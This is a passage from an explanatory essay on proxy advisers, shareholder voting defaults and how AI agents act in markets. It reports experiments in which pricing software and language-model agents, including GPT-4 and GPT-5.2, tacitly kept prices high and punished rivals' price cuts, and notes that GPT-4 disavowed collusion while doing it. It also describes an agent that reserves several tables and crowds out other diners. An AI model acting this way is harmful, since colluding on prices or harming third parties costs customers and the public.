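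Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen avoided this problem in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). When ISS reviewed executive pay in 2010 and 2011, it looked more closely at companies whose one- and three-year share returns were below their industry's median. Companies just below the cut-off were therefore more likely to get a negative recommendation than companies just above it, even though they were otherwise nearly identical. By comparing these companies, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced shareholders' support for executive pay by about 25 percentage points.

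Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan reached a much lower figure in *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010). They studied director elections, allowed for other reasons why shareholders might oppose a director, and concluded that ISS's recommendation moved 6% to 10% of votes, which can still decide a close election. Both estimates may be right. Advisory votes on pay were new to most US companies in 2011, so investors had little experience to draw on, and Malenko and Shen's figure applies only to companies near the cut-off.

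Some fund managers follow their proxy adviser almost automatically. The adviser's software can fill in a ballot and submit it unless someone at the fund changes it. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry, in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015), found that more than a quarter of US mutual funds relied almost entirely on the adviser ISS. Funds that had more to gain from researching votes themselves were less likely to rely on ISS. The funds that voted most independently also tended to earn higher risk-adjusted returns, but this may be because good managers are good at both voting and investing.

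*The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018) counted 175 asset managers, together managing more than $5 trillion, whose votes matched ISS's recommendations at least 95% of the time. Its publisher, the American Council for Capital Formation, is a business-backed group critical of proxy advisers. High agreement alone doesn't show that managers defer to ISS, because ISS opposed only 3% of uncontested director nominees in 2026. A manager who voted for every one of them without consulting ISS would have agreed with it 97% of the time. To find out who is deferring, researchers have to look at the few votes where ISS disagrees with the board.

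Managers may also vote with ISS because its recommendations already reflect their views. ISS consults investors when it writes its policies, and a client can pay it to apply the client's own policy instead. Daly himself sees nothing inherently wrong with using an adviser under specific instructions and regular review. A fund with three employees can't read thousands of ballots, so without an adviser it would more likely vote with management or not vote at all than do careful research.

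Still, advice that hundreds of investors share can change what companies do before anyone votes. In *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015), David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal found that many companies changed executives' pay to match the advisers' known preferences. Share prices fell slightly when companies did this, which suggests that investors thought the changes made the companies worse.

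### Advice for both sides

ISS has a second business that sells governance advice to companies. A company can buy help with its pay plan from one part of ISS while another part tells shareholders whether to approve that plan. ISS keeps the two businesses separate and says that the people who write recommendations don't know who the corporate clients are.

In *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (2018), Tao Li tested whether this conflict matters. Glass Lewis, which entered the market in 2003, did not sell such consulting. Li found that once Glass Lewis began to cover a company, ISS's recommendations became less favourable to that company's management. This suggests that ISS had been too lenient while investors had nothing to compare its advice with. It also suggests that competition helps more here than in credit rating and auditing, probably because here the investors choose the adviser. But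 new firms rarely enter the market, and two decades later the same two firms have nearly all of it.

### Voting for people who never answer

People who own shares directly receive their own ballots, but individual investors vote about 30% of the time, compared with 77% for institutions (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). The law must determine what happens to unvoted shares.

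Under New York Stock Exchange rules, a broker that has received no instructions from a customer ten days before a meeting may vote the customer's shares only on "routine" matters. Until 2010 these included uncontested elections of directors, and brokers usually voted for the board's candidates. Suppose shareholders cast 40 million votes for a director and 45 million against, and brokers hold another 15 million shares for customers who sent no instructions. If the brokers vote for the director, she wins by 55 million to 45 million, even though most of the shares whose owners expressed a view were voted against her.

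In 2010, the exchange stopped treating director elections as routine, and Congress barred brokers from voting on executive pay without shareholders' instructions. Brokers can still vote without instructions on the choice of auditor, which is rarely controversial. Those votes help a company reach its quorum, the minimum number of shares that must take part for a meeting to count.

A new arrangement lets companies collect many of these missing votes again. In September 2025 SEC staff allowed the oil company Exxon Mobil to ask individual shareholders for a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. A year later SEC staff cleared similar programmes at Tesla and Goldman Sachs, and told other companies that they could copy Tesla's. Shareholders in Goldman's programme can leave it or change a particular vote. Individuals own roughly 30% of Goldman's shares, so if holders of a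 third of those shares enrolled, the board would start each vote with about 10% of all shares behind it.

Shareholders must agree to this once, which a broker vote does not require. But companies need not offer any alternative, such as a standing instruction to vote against the board or to limit executives' pay. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, called the design "blatantly one-sided" and proposed letting investors set instructions based on their own priorities. SEC staff have since said that a programme may let people follow a third party's recommendations, subject to some conditions. Companies made little use of these programmes in 2026, so their effect on results is still unknown.

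The SEC has proposed widening another default. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would let companies use their own discretion more often when they vote shareholders' proxies on proposals that come up at a meeting but are not in the company's own voting materials. Shareholders could opt out, but that would protect only those who notice the option.

### Giving the choice back to savers

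Fund managers have begun to give savers more say through pass-through voting. A saver normally picks a voting policy from a menu, and the fund follows it when voting her share of the holdings. More than 900 funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from about 400, according to Almazora's *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (2026).

Vanguard runs the largest programme for individuals, Investor Choice. Vanguard (2026) reported that participation grew more than sixfold in a year, from 82,000 people to 507,000, and that participating assets grew nearly 17-fold. But Vanguard had also opened the programme to many more people, including investors in its S&P 500 fund. Eligible assets grew about 15-fold, so the share taking part hardly changed. BlackRock's Voting Choice, which began in 2022 with institutions such as pension funds, shows a similar pattern (source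 for starting figures: Markets Media, *BlackRock Expands Voting Choice to More Clients*, 2022).

| Programme | Eligible assets | Assets taking part | Share taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, 2025 | $264 billion | $9 billion | 3.4% |
| Vanguard, 2026 | about $4 trillion | $151 billion | 3.8% |
| BlackRock, June 2022 | $2.3 trillion | $530 billion | 23% |
| BlackRock, June 2026 | $3.96 trillion | $923 billion | 23% |

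Pension funds have staff and trustees who can consider such questions, which probably explains most of the difference between the two firms. Nearly 22 million people can use Vanguard's programme, according to Vanguard's *Investor Choice*, so only about 2.3% do. People can sincerely want a say and still never get round to using the programme. In an Ipsos survey of 914 investors that Vanguard commissioned, 85% said it was important for managers to consider their preferences, and 55% said they were strongly interested in such programmes.

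Weighted by assets, 28% of the savers who chose a policy in Vanguard's programme picked the fund's own, which would have applied if they had done nothing. The most popular choice, at 38%, was to vote with the company's board. Only about 2.7% of the eligible money moved to a policy other than Vanguard's, so Vanguard's default still decides nearly all the votes. That isn't a reason to scrap the programme, because savers who trust Vanguard lose nothing by choosing its policy.

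The first participants also differed from later ones. In 2023, 45% chose a Glass Lewis policy focused on environmental and social issues, but by 2026, 12% did. Vanguard had added other options in the meantime, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean anyone changed their mind. A data trust that consulted only its most active members could easily mistake their views for everyone's.

Savers who reject their manager's judgement often get a proxy adviser's instead. Egan-Jones, Glass Lewis and ISS wrote all 16 outside policies on BlackRock's menu. A Catholic investor can choose between a Glass Lewis policy and an ISS one. The menu still gives her more influence than she had, because she can choose between sets of values, but she relies on the same few firms to apply them to 4,500 proposals. For some savers, another intermediary chooses the policy. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors choose a Vanguard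 policy for more than a million people.

### Washington turns against the advisers

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that accused the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis of putting political causes ahead of investors' returns. The order directed the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department to increase oversight of proxy advisers (Huber, Rosemergy and colleagues, 2025, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisors*). According to Daly, the SEC must consider whether advisers should register with it and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. It must also consider whether managers that habitually follow one adviser are acting as a group, which could require them to disclose more.

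In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it would not take action against ISS. The department cited "significant competition concerns" about market concentration, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

The SEC followed with new guidance for fund managers at the start of December. A manager and its client may agree that the manager will not vote, will vote only on matters such as mergers, or will only abstain. The manager must fully disclose the arrangement and get the client's informed consent. When the client is a fund, however, the fund's board sets the terms, so the woman would not be asked. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said two days later that managers who use proxy advisers remain responsible for their votes, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

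The guidance also covers mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. This gives the other shareholders more power, so a representative that declines to take a side can still help one. Suppose a founder owns 30% of a company and index funds own 25%. If the funds mirror everyone else, the other 75% of shares decide the result, and the founder owns 40% of those.

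States have had less success. Texas passed a law in 2025 that would have made advisers warn clients when their advice rested on non-financial factors. A federal judge temporarily blocked it as viewpoint discrimination, and the Texas attorney general then began investigating both firms. Banking Dive reports that the attorneys general of Florida and Mississippi have investigated them too. The SEC had tried to regulate voting advice in 2020 by treating it as soliciting votes, but a federal appeals court rejected that reading of the law in July 2025.

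Concentration is a fair reason to worry about proxy advisers, whatever their politics. But several of these measures target the content of the advice, and a government that can punish an adviser for its views could also punish a consumer association for shopping advice the government dislikes.

### Replacing the adviser with software

JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using outside proxy advisers for US votes in early 2026. Its in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, now gathers and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, and the bank's stewardship team makes the decisions. Wells Fargo also dropped its proxy adviser, ISS, and moved to an internal platform built on Broadridge technology (*Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

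Software removes much of the cost that made managers depend on advisers, but it brings back the conflict of interest that advisers were meant to solve. JPMorgan lends to and advises many large companies, and it can no longer cite an outside recommendation when it votes on their executives' pay. Its own staff set up the software, so they could give it the bank's preferences without outsiders knowing. Its published votes should eventually show whether it is more lenient with its banking clients than ISS would have been.

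Daly hopes that AI agents will soon review hundreds of ballots against a client's stated values, almost for free. If savers could use them too, the woman might get 4,500 considered votes after one conversation about her values. But a market of many AI systems could be less diverse than it looks. The nine models that Kohli tested made such similar mistakes that they were equivalent to only about two independent judges, and there are already two large proxy advisers.

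Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would end its single standard recommendation in 2027 and give clients several perspectives to choose from, such as one aligned with management and one focused on sustainability. ISS told Bloomberg, in *Vanguard adds 14t sp funds to investor proxy program* (2025), that it would keep giving advice to investors who want it. If clients pick different perspectives, fewer of them will vote as a bloc. But a busy manager may well pick one perspective and keep it for years.

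So far the pressure has done little to reduce ISS's influence. The Harvard forum's review of the 2026 season concluded that the effect of ISS's recommendations often grew. Where ISS advised voting against executive pay, for instance, opposition rose, though ISS had also become more selective about when to give that advice. JPMorgan had left, but most of ISS's clients still had their old arrangements.

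### Buying insurance is not electing a board

If 2.3% of eligible savers choose a voting policy, a shopping agent's settings page will probably not protect many people either. Suppose the provider of the woman's agent sends full claims histories to every insurer unless the user objects. A rule reversing that default could reach more people than a consumer group that spent years urging users to change the setting. The same applies to a list of "preferred" insurers, which a provider could fill with companies that pay it. Lawmakers should worry more about what an agent does for someone who never opens the settings than about how many choices it offers.

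A few firms are also likely to dominate the business of checking policies, because one firm can study an insurer's terms once and sell the result to every guardian agent. Insurers would then write policies to pass that firm's test, as companies adjusted executives' pay to suit ISS. If the firm checked for the words "burst pipes", an insurer might reword the exclusion as "gradual seepage". A second testing firm would help, provided that agents' providers couldn't choose the easier test.

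A law like the AI AGENT Act could repeat the mistake of 2003 if it let a provider satisfy its duty of care by buying a certificate and storing logs. Inspectors would do better to test what the agents buy, for example with the planted bad policies described earlier.

In some ways, fund managers have a much easier task than shopping agents. A company normally sends out its voting materials weeks before the meeting, and ISS publishes its advice about two weeks before, so a person has time to disagree. Each question on a ballot has only two or three possible answers, while insurance policies can differ in hundreds of ways. US mutual funds have also had to publish their votes since 2004, which let Iliev and Lowry identify the funds that copied ISS. Nobody can yet do the same for shopping agents, because their purchases and rejected quotes are private. Providers could publish totals that don't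 identify customers, such as how often their agents chose each insurer and how often that insurer was the cheapest.

The woman also has more at stake when she buys insurance. A better vote might earn her $1, and other shareholders would get most of the benefit, but a better policy would save her $290, all of it hers. She may therefore watch her shopping agent more closely than savers watch their ballots, as long as somebody tells her what the bad policy cost.

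She can't simply abstain either. A fund that doesn't vote keeps its shares, but her house will be uninsured if her agent doesn't buy a policy by the end of the month.

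## Who represents people who are not party to the deal?

A loyal agent can still harm people it doesn't work for. If a man asks his agent for a good table on Saturday, it might reserve tables at four restaurants and cancel three that afternoon. He gets his choice of restaurant, while other diners find those restaurants full. The agent's duty of loyalty doesn't help them, because they are not its clients.

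Loyal agents can also harm their own users when enough of them behave the same way. Suppose an insurer spends 50 cents on data to prepare a quote. If a customer's agent asks twenty insurers, they spend $10 in total. Quotes are free to the customer, so a more diligent agent might ask 200, and the insurers would then spend $100 to sell one policy. If every customer's agent did this, premiums would rise to cover the cost, and no customer could avoid the increase by telling their own agent to ask for fewer quotes.

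Hadfield and Koh describe a similar danger in bargaining. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal often gets better terms, and people can make their AI agents as stubborn as they like. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $60 for a bicycle and its owner would accept $40, which leaves $20 for them to share. If each tells an agent to hold out for $15 of that $20, there is no sale.

### Software that learns not to compete

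Researchers have studied this kind of harm most closely in pricing, where a seller's software can serve the seller faithfully at the customers' expense.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms that left their prices to Q-learning, a form of trial and error. The software keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation, and corrects one entry after every round. There were 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table had 3,375 entries. The software began by choosing at random and experimented less as time went on. The researchers measured the result as

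Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>)

where π is a firm's average profit, π<sub>N</sub> its profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>M</sub> its profit if a monopolist set both prices. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It came out between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how the programs learned, with 1,000 runs for each setting.

The programs had learned to punish each other for price cuts. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Programs that gave little weight to future profits kept prices much closer to the competitive level, which suggests that the threat of punishment kept prices high. But with typical settings the programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much sooner.

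Evidence also comes from real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations that suddenly began to behave differently, for example by changing prices more often or reacting faster to rivals. Stations that bought the software might have raised their margins anyway, so the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

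Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary of the study that margins rose by about 15% on average. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if all of the stations had adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. If the software had merely predicted demand better, margins should have risen at lone stations too. Adopters also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut. These results are good evidence of weaker competition, though nobody outside the companies has seen how the software works.

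A loyal shopping agent could have found drivers in those areas the cheapest station, but this would have been little help because every station would have been more expensive than before. Germany also makes stations publish their prices, which helps drivers compare them and helps the stations' software track competitors' prices.

Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran a similar market with two GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for the next round and set a price. Their instructions were to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, and they could communicate only through their prices. The agents still consistently charged more than the competitive price.

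Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. One version pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Another repeated the goal of profit instead, which led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could write either sentence without suspecting that it would affect her customers. An agent also set higher prices when the researchers added a warning about price wars to its notes, so avoiding price wars was probably part of the cause. GPT-4 replied that it would not help sellers collude, so asking a model is a poor test of how it will set prices.

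### What newer models do

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Customers paid an average price of 1.79, about 22% more than the competitive price of 1.47. The monopoly price was 1.92.

Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) used the same model and a very similar set-up, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Its sessions were shorter, and in two of them prices were still falling at round 100, so the results may differ partly because the studies stopped at different points. GPT-5.2 can keep prices high, but it doesn't do so reliably.

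Tran and Yu also tested whether the agents would defend a high price. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a rival interested only in immediate profit would have matched about a third of it. None of the other eight untrained pricing agents punished a cut. They tested the newer GPT-5.5 only as a trader, and it behaved competitively in that role.

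They then trained small models against different opponents. Two of the resulting pairs charged almost identical prices, about twice their costs, and earned the same profits. One pair would have matched a 10% price cut, while the other would have ignored it. A regulator who looked only at prices could not tell the pairs apart, but they call for different remedies. Where price cuts are ignored, a firm could profit by undercutting, so encouraging a new competitor might be enough.

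How a company sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only periodically moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

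Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers instead in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
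| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

This is fairly reassuring for the woman, who has twenty insurers to choose from, and less so for a driver with two petrol stations nearby. But the twenty insurers may not compete like separate sellers if they all rent their pricing software from one company.

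### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to ProPublica, federal prosecutors alleged that it used confidential data from competing landlords, which let them compete less and charge more. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the landlords don't have to talk to each other because they all deal with the same hub.

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents and to stop training its models on active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). It also agreed to end the market surveys that collected such data. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according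 to Rico's 2025 report for the Associated Press. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could mostly carry on as before.

Taft may be too dismissive, since private data can make coordination much easier. But the settlement wouldn't prevent what happened in Fish and colleagues' experiment, where the agents knew nothing about their rivals except their prices, which anyone can see in many markets. Clark and Ershov note that competition authorities usually look for communication between companies. In most countries, a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices then rise.

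### Someone to speak for electricity customers

Tenants were not a party to the federal case against RealPage, but members of the public could comment on the proposed settlements. The Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists the government's response to comments on the settlement with Greystar, a large landlord. Most US states give electricity customers a much stronger voice.

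An electric utility usually has a local monopoly, so a state commission sets its prices after a formal hearing. The utility sends lawyers and accountants. According to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, legislatures created independent consumer advocates because households have a lot at stake but can't realistically take part in such complex proceedings.

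The governor, the legislature or the attorney general may appoint the advocate. The money comes from the state budget or a fee on utility bills, though some non-profit advocates rely on donations, membership dues or payments for taking part in hearings. Seven states have more than one advocate and five have none, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy. An advocate can typically demand the utility's records, call experts, question witnesses and appeal to a court, but it can't set the price.

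Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied utility rate reviews from 1980 to 2007. In these reviews, commissions decide, among other things, how much profit a utility may earn on its shareholders' money. In states with consumer advocates, commissions allowed a return 0.45 percentage points lower, which reduced the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million a year, or 3.7%. Utilities in these states also had fewer rate reviews, perhaps because they put off asking for increases.

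RMI, a US energy research organisation, cites a 2013 study that found household bills were $42 a year lower in some states where advocates intervened. No household would hire a lawyer to save $42, but a million households would together save $42 million a year.

States did not adopt advocates at random. Holburn's *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* found that Democratic governments were more likely to create them when unsure of re-election, apparently to protect their policies from their successors. Such states may have had tougher commissions even without advocates. Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for differences between states, but no adjustment can completely rule this out.

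Household rates were also lower relative to other customers' rates, so businesses may have paid for part of the saving. An advocate loyal to households can harm people outside the group, just as a shopping agent can. But without one, the best-organised customers tend to have the most say. In Ontario, which had no such office, large industrial and commercial users dominated consumer representation, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016).

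### Ratings, public agents and buying groups

Consumer Reports and Stanford plan an open rating service that will cover how well agents perform and what duties they owe their users. It could help people choose an agent, but one that reserves four tables for a user who needs one might score well on loyalty. The ratings would need a separate measure of harm to others. A consumer organisation that ran its own agent could limit it to one reservation, but its users might then leave for a pushier rival. Getting agents to show this restraint probably requires a rule that binds every provider.

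Stronger agents can get better prices, and sellers may make up for those discounts by charging more to customers with weaker agents. A public agent would address this problem. Giving ten million poorer households a $20-a-month agent subscription would cost $2.4 billion a year, but a public agent that handled only a few important purchases, such as insurance, loans and rent, could cost much less. The government would then run software with detailed information about people's finances, so an independent body should hold the records.

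Buying together can give people bargaining power that a better individual agent can't. It can also make high prices harder to sustain. Suppose twenty insurers keep prices high and share $20 million a year in extra profit, or $1 million each. If they change prices daily, an insurer that undercuts the rest gains at most about $55,000 before the others respond. If all their customers buy through one sealed auction a year, that insurer could take nearly $20 million. Keeping prices high would earn it less, because $1 million a year forever is worth about $11 million at 10% interest. With only two insurers, each would give up $10 million a year by undercutting, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even with the auction.

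### When a shared agent becomes a hub

Competition law rarely causes problems for households that buy together for their own use, but businesses have to be more careful. If three rival cafés buy coffee through one agent, it has access to what each of them pays and how much each expects to sell. It could use that information to get them a discount or to help them raise their prices together. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause problems if the businesses' combined share is no more than 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell.

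A household buying group could still help sellers coordinate. Its agent would collect quotes from all twenty insurers, and if it told the losers what the winner had charged, they would know at once who had undercut them and by how much. The group should keep each insurer's quote secret from the others. The danger is greater if the same provider also runs the insurers' sales agents, because it would be in the position RealPage allegedly held among landlords. Having separate companies run the buyers' and sellers' agents would be safer, though a large provider could argue that internal barriers are enough.

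Members also need to see some of what the agent hides from insurers, or they can't tell whether it chose well. An auditor could check the quotes on their behalf and publish the results months later, when insurers would find them less useful for punishing a competitor that cut its price.

### An advocate for fast markets

A consumer advocate for these markets would need timestamped prices, quotes and costs from across the market, with customers' names removed. No individual agent has these records. One customer's provider can see her insurance quotes, for example, but it can't tell whether insurers are charging everyone 20% too much.

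It would also need the right to test sellers' agents by forcing a price cut in a simulated market, as Tran and Yu did. If nobody can copy an agent while it is running, they suggest building a replica of the market. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that the replica should also reproduce how often an agent changes its prices and what it sees.

Utility advocates have months to prepare for a hearing, but pricing agents that changed their prices every minute would complete 300 rounds of pricing in five hours. An advocate couldn't argue about each price, but it could ask a regulator for a temporary order. A two-day price freeze would do less harm than a trading halt, since people could still buy. The freeze would hurt a seller whose costs had just risen, so the regulator would need evidence before ordering it and a deadline for lifting it.

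The advocate might achieve more by seeking changes to the rules. It could propose limiting how often sellers change their prices, or preventing any one company from supplying pricing software to most of a local market. It could also ask to join the groups that write technical standards such as the Personal Agent Protocol, which no consumer organisation helped to develop.

Customers could pay for the office through a small fee, as many electricity customers do. If ten million people made one purchase a month through an agent, a fee of one cent per purchase would raise $1.2 million a year, enough for a small staff.

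The advocate would have to favour some of the people it represents over others. If it persuaded a regulator to stop insurers asking about past claims, the woman with the burst pipe would pay less and her neighbours slightly more. Many utility advocates limit this problem by representing only household customers in a few industries, and an advocate for agent markets would probably need a similarly narrow role.
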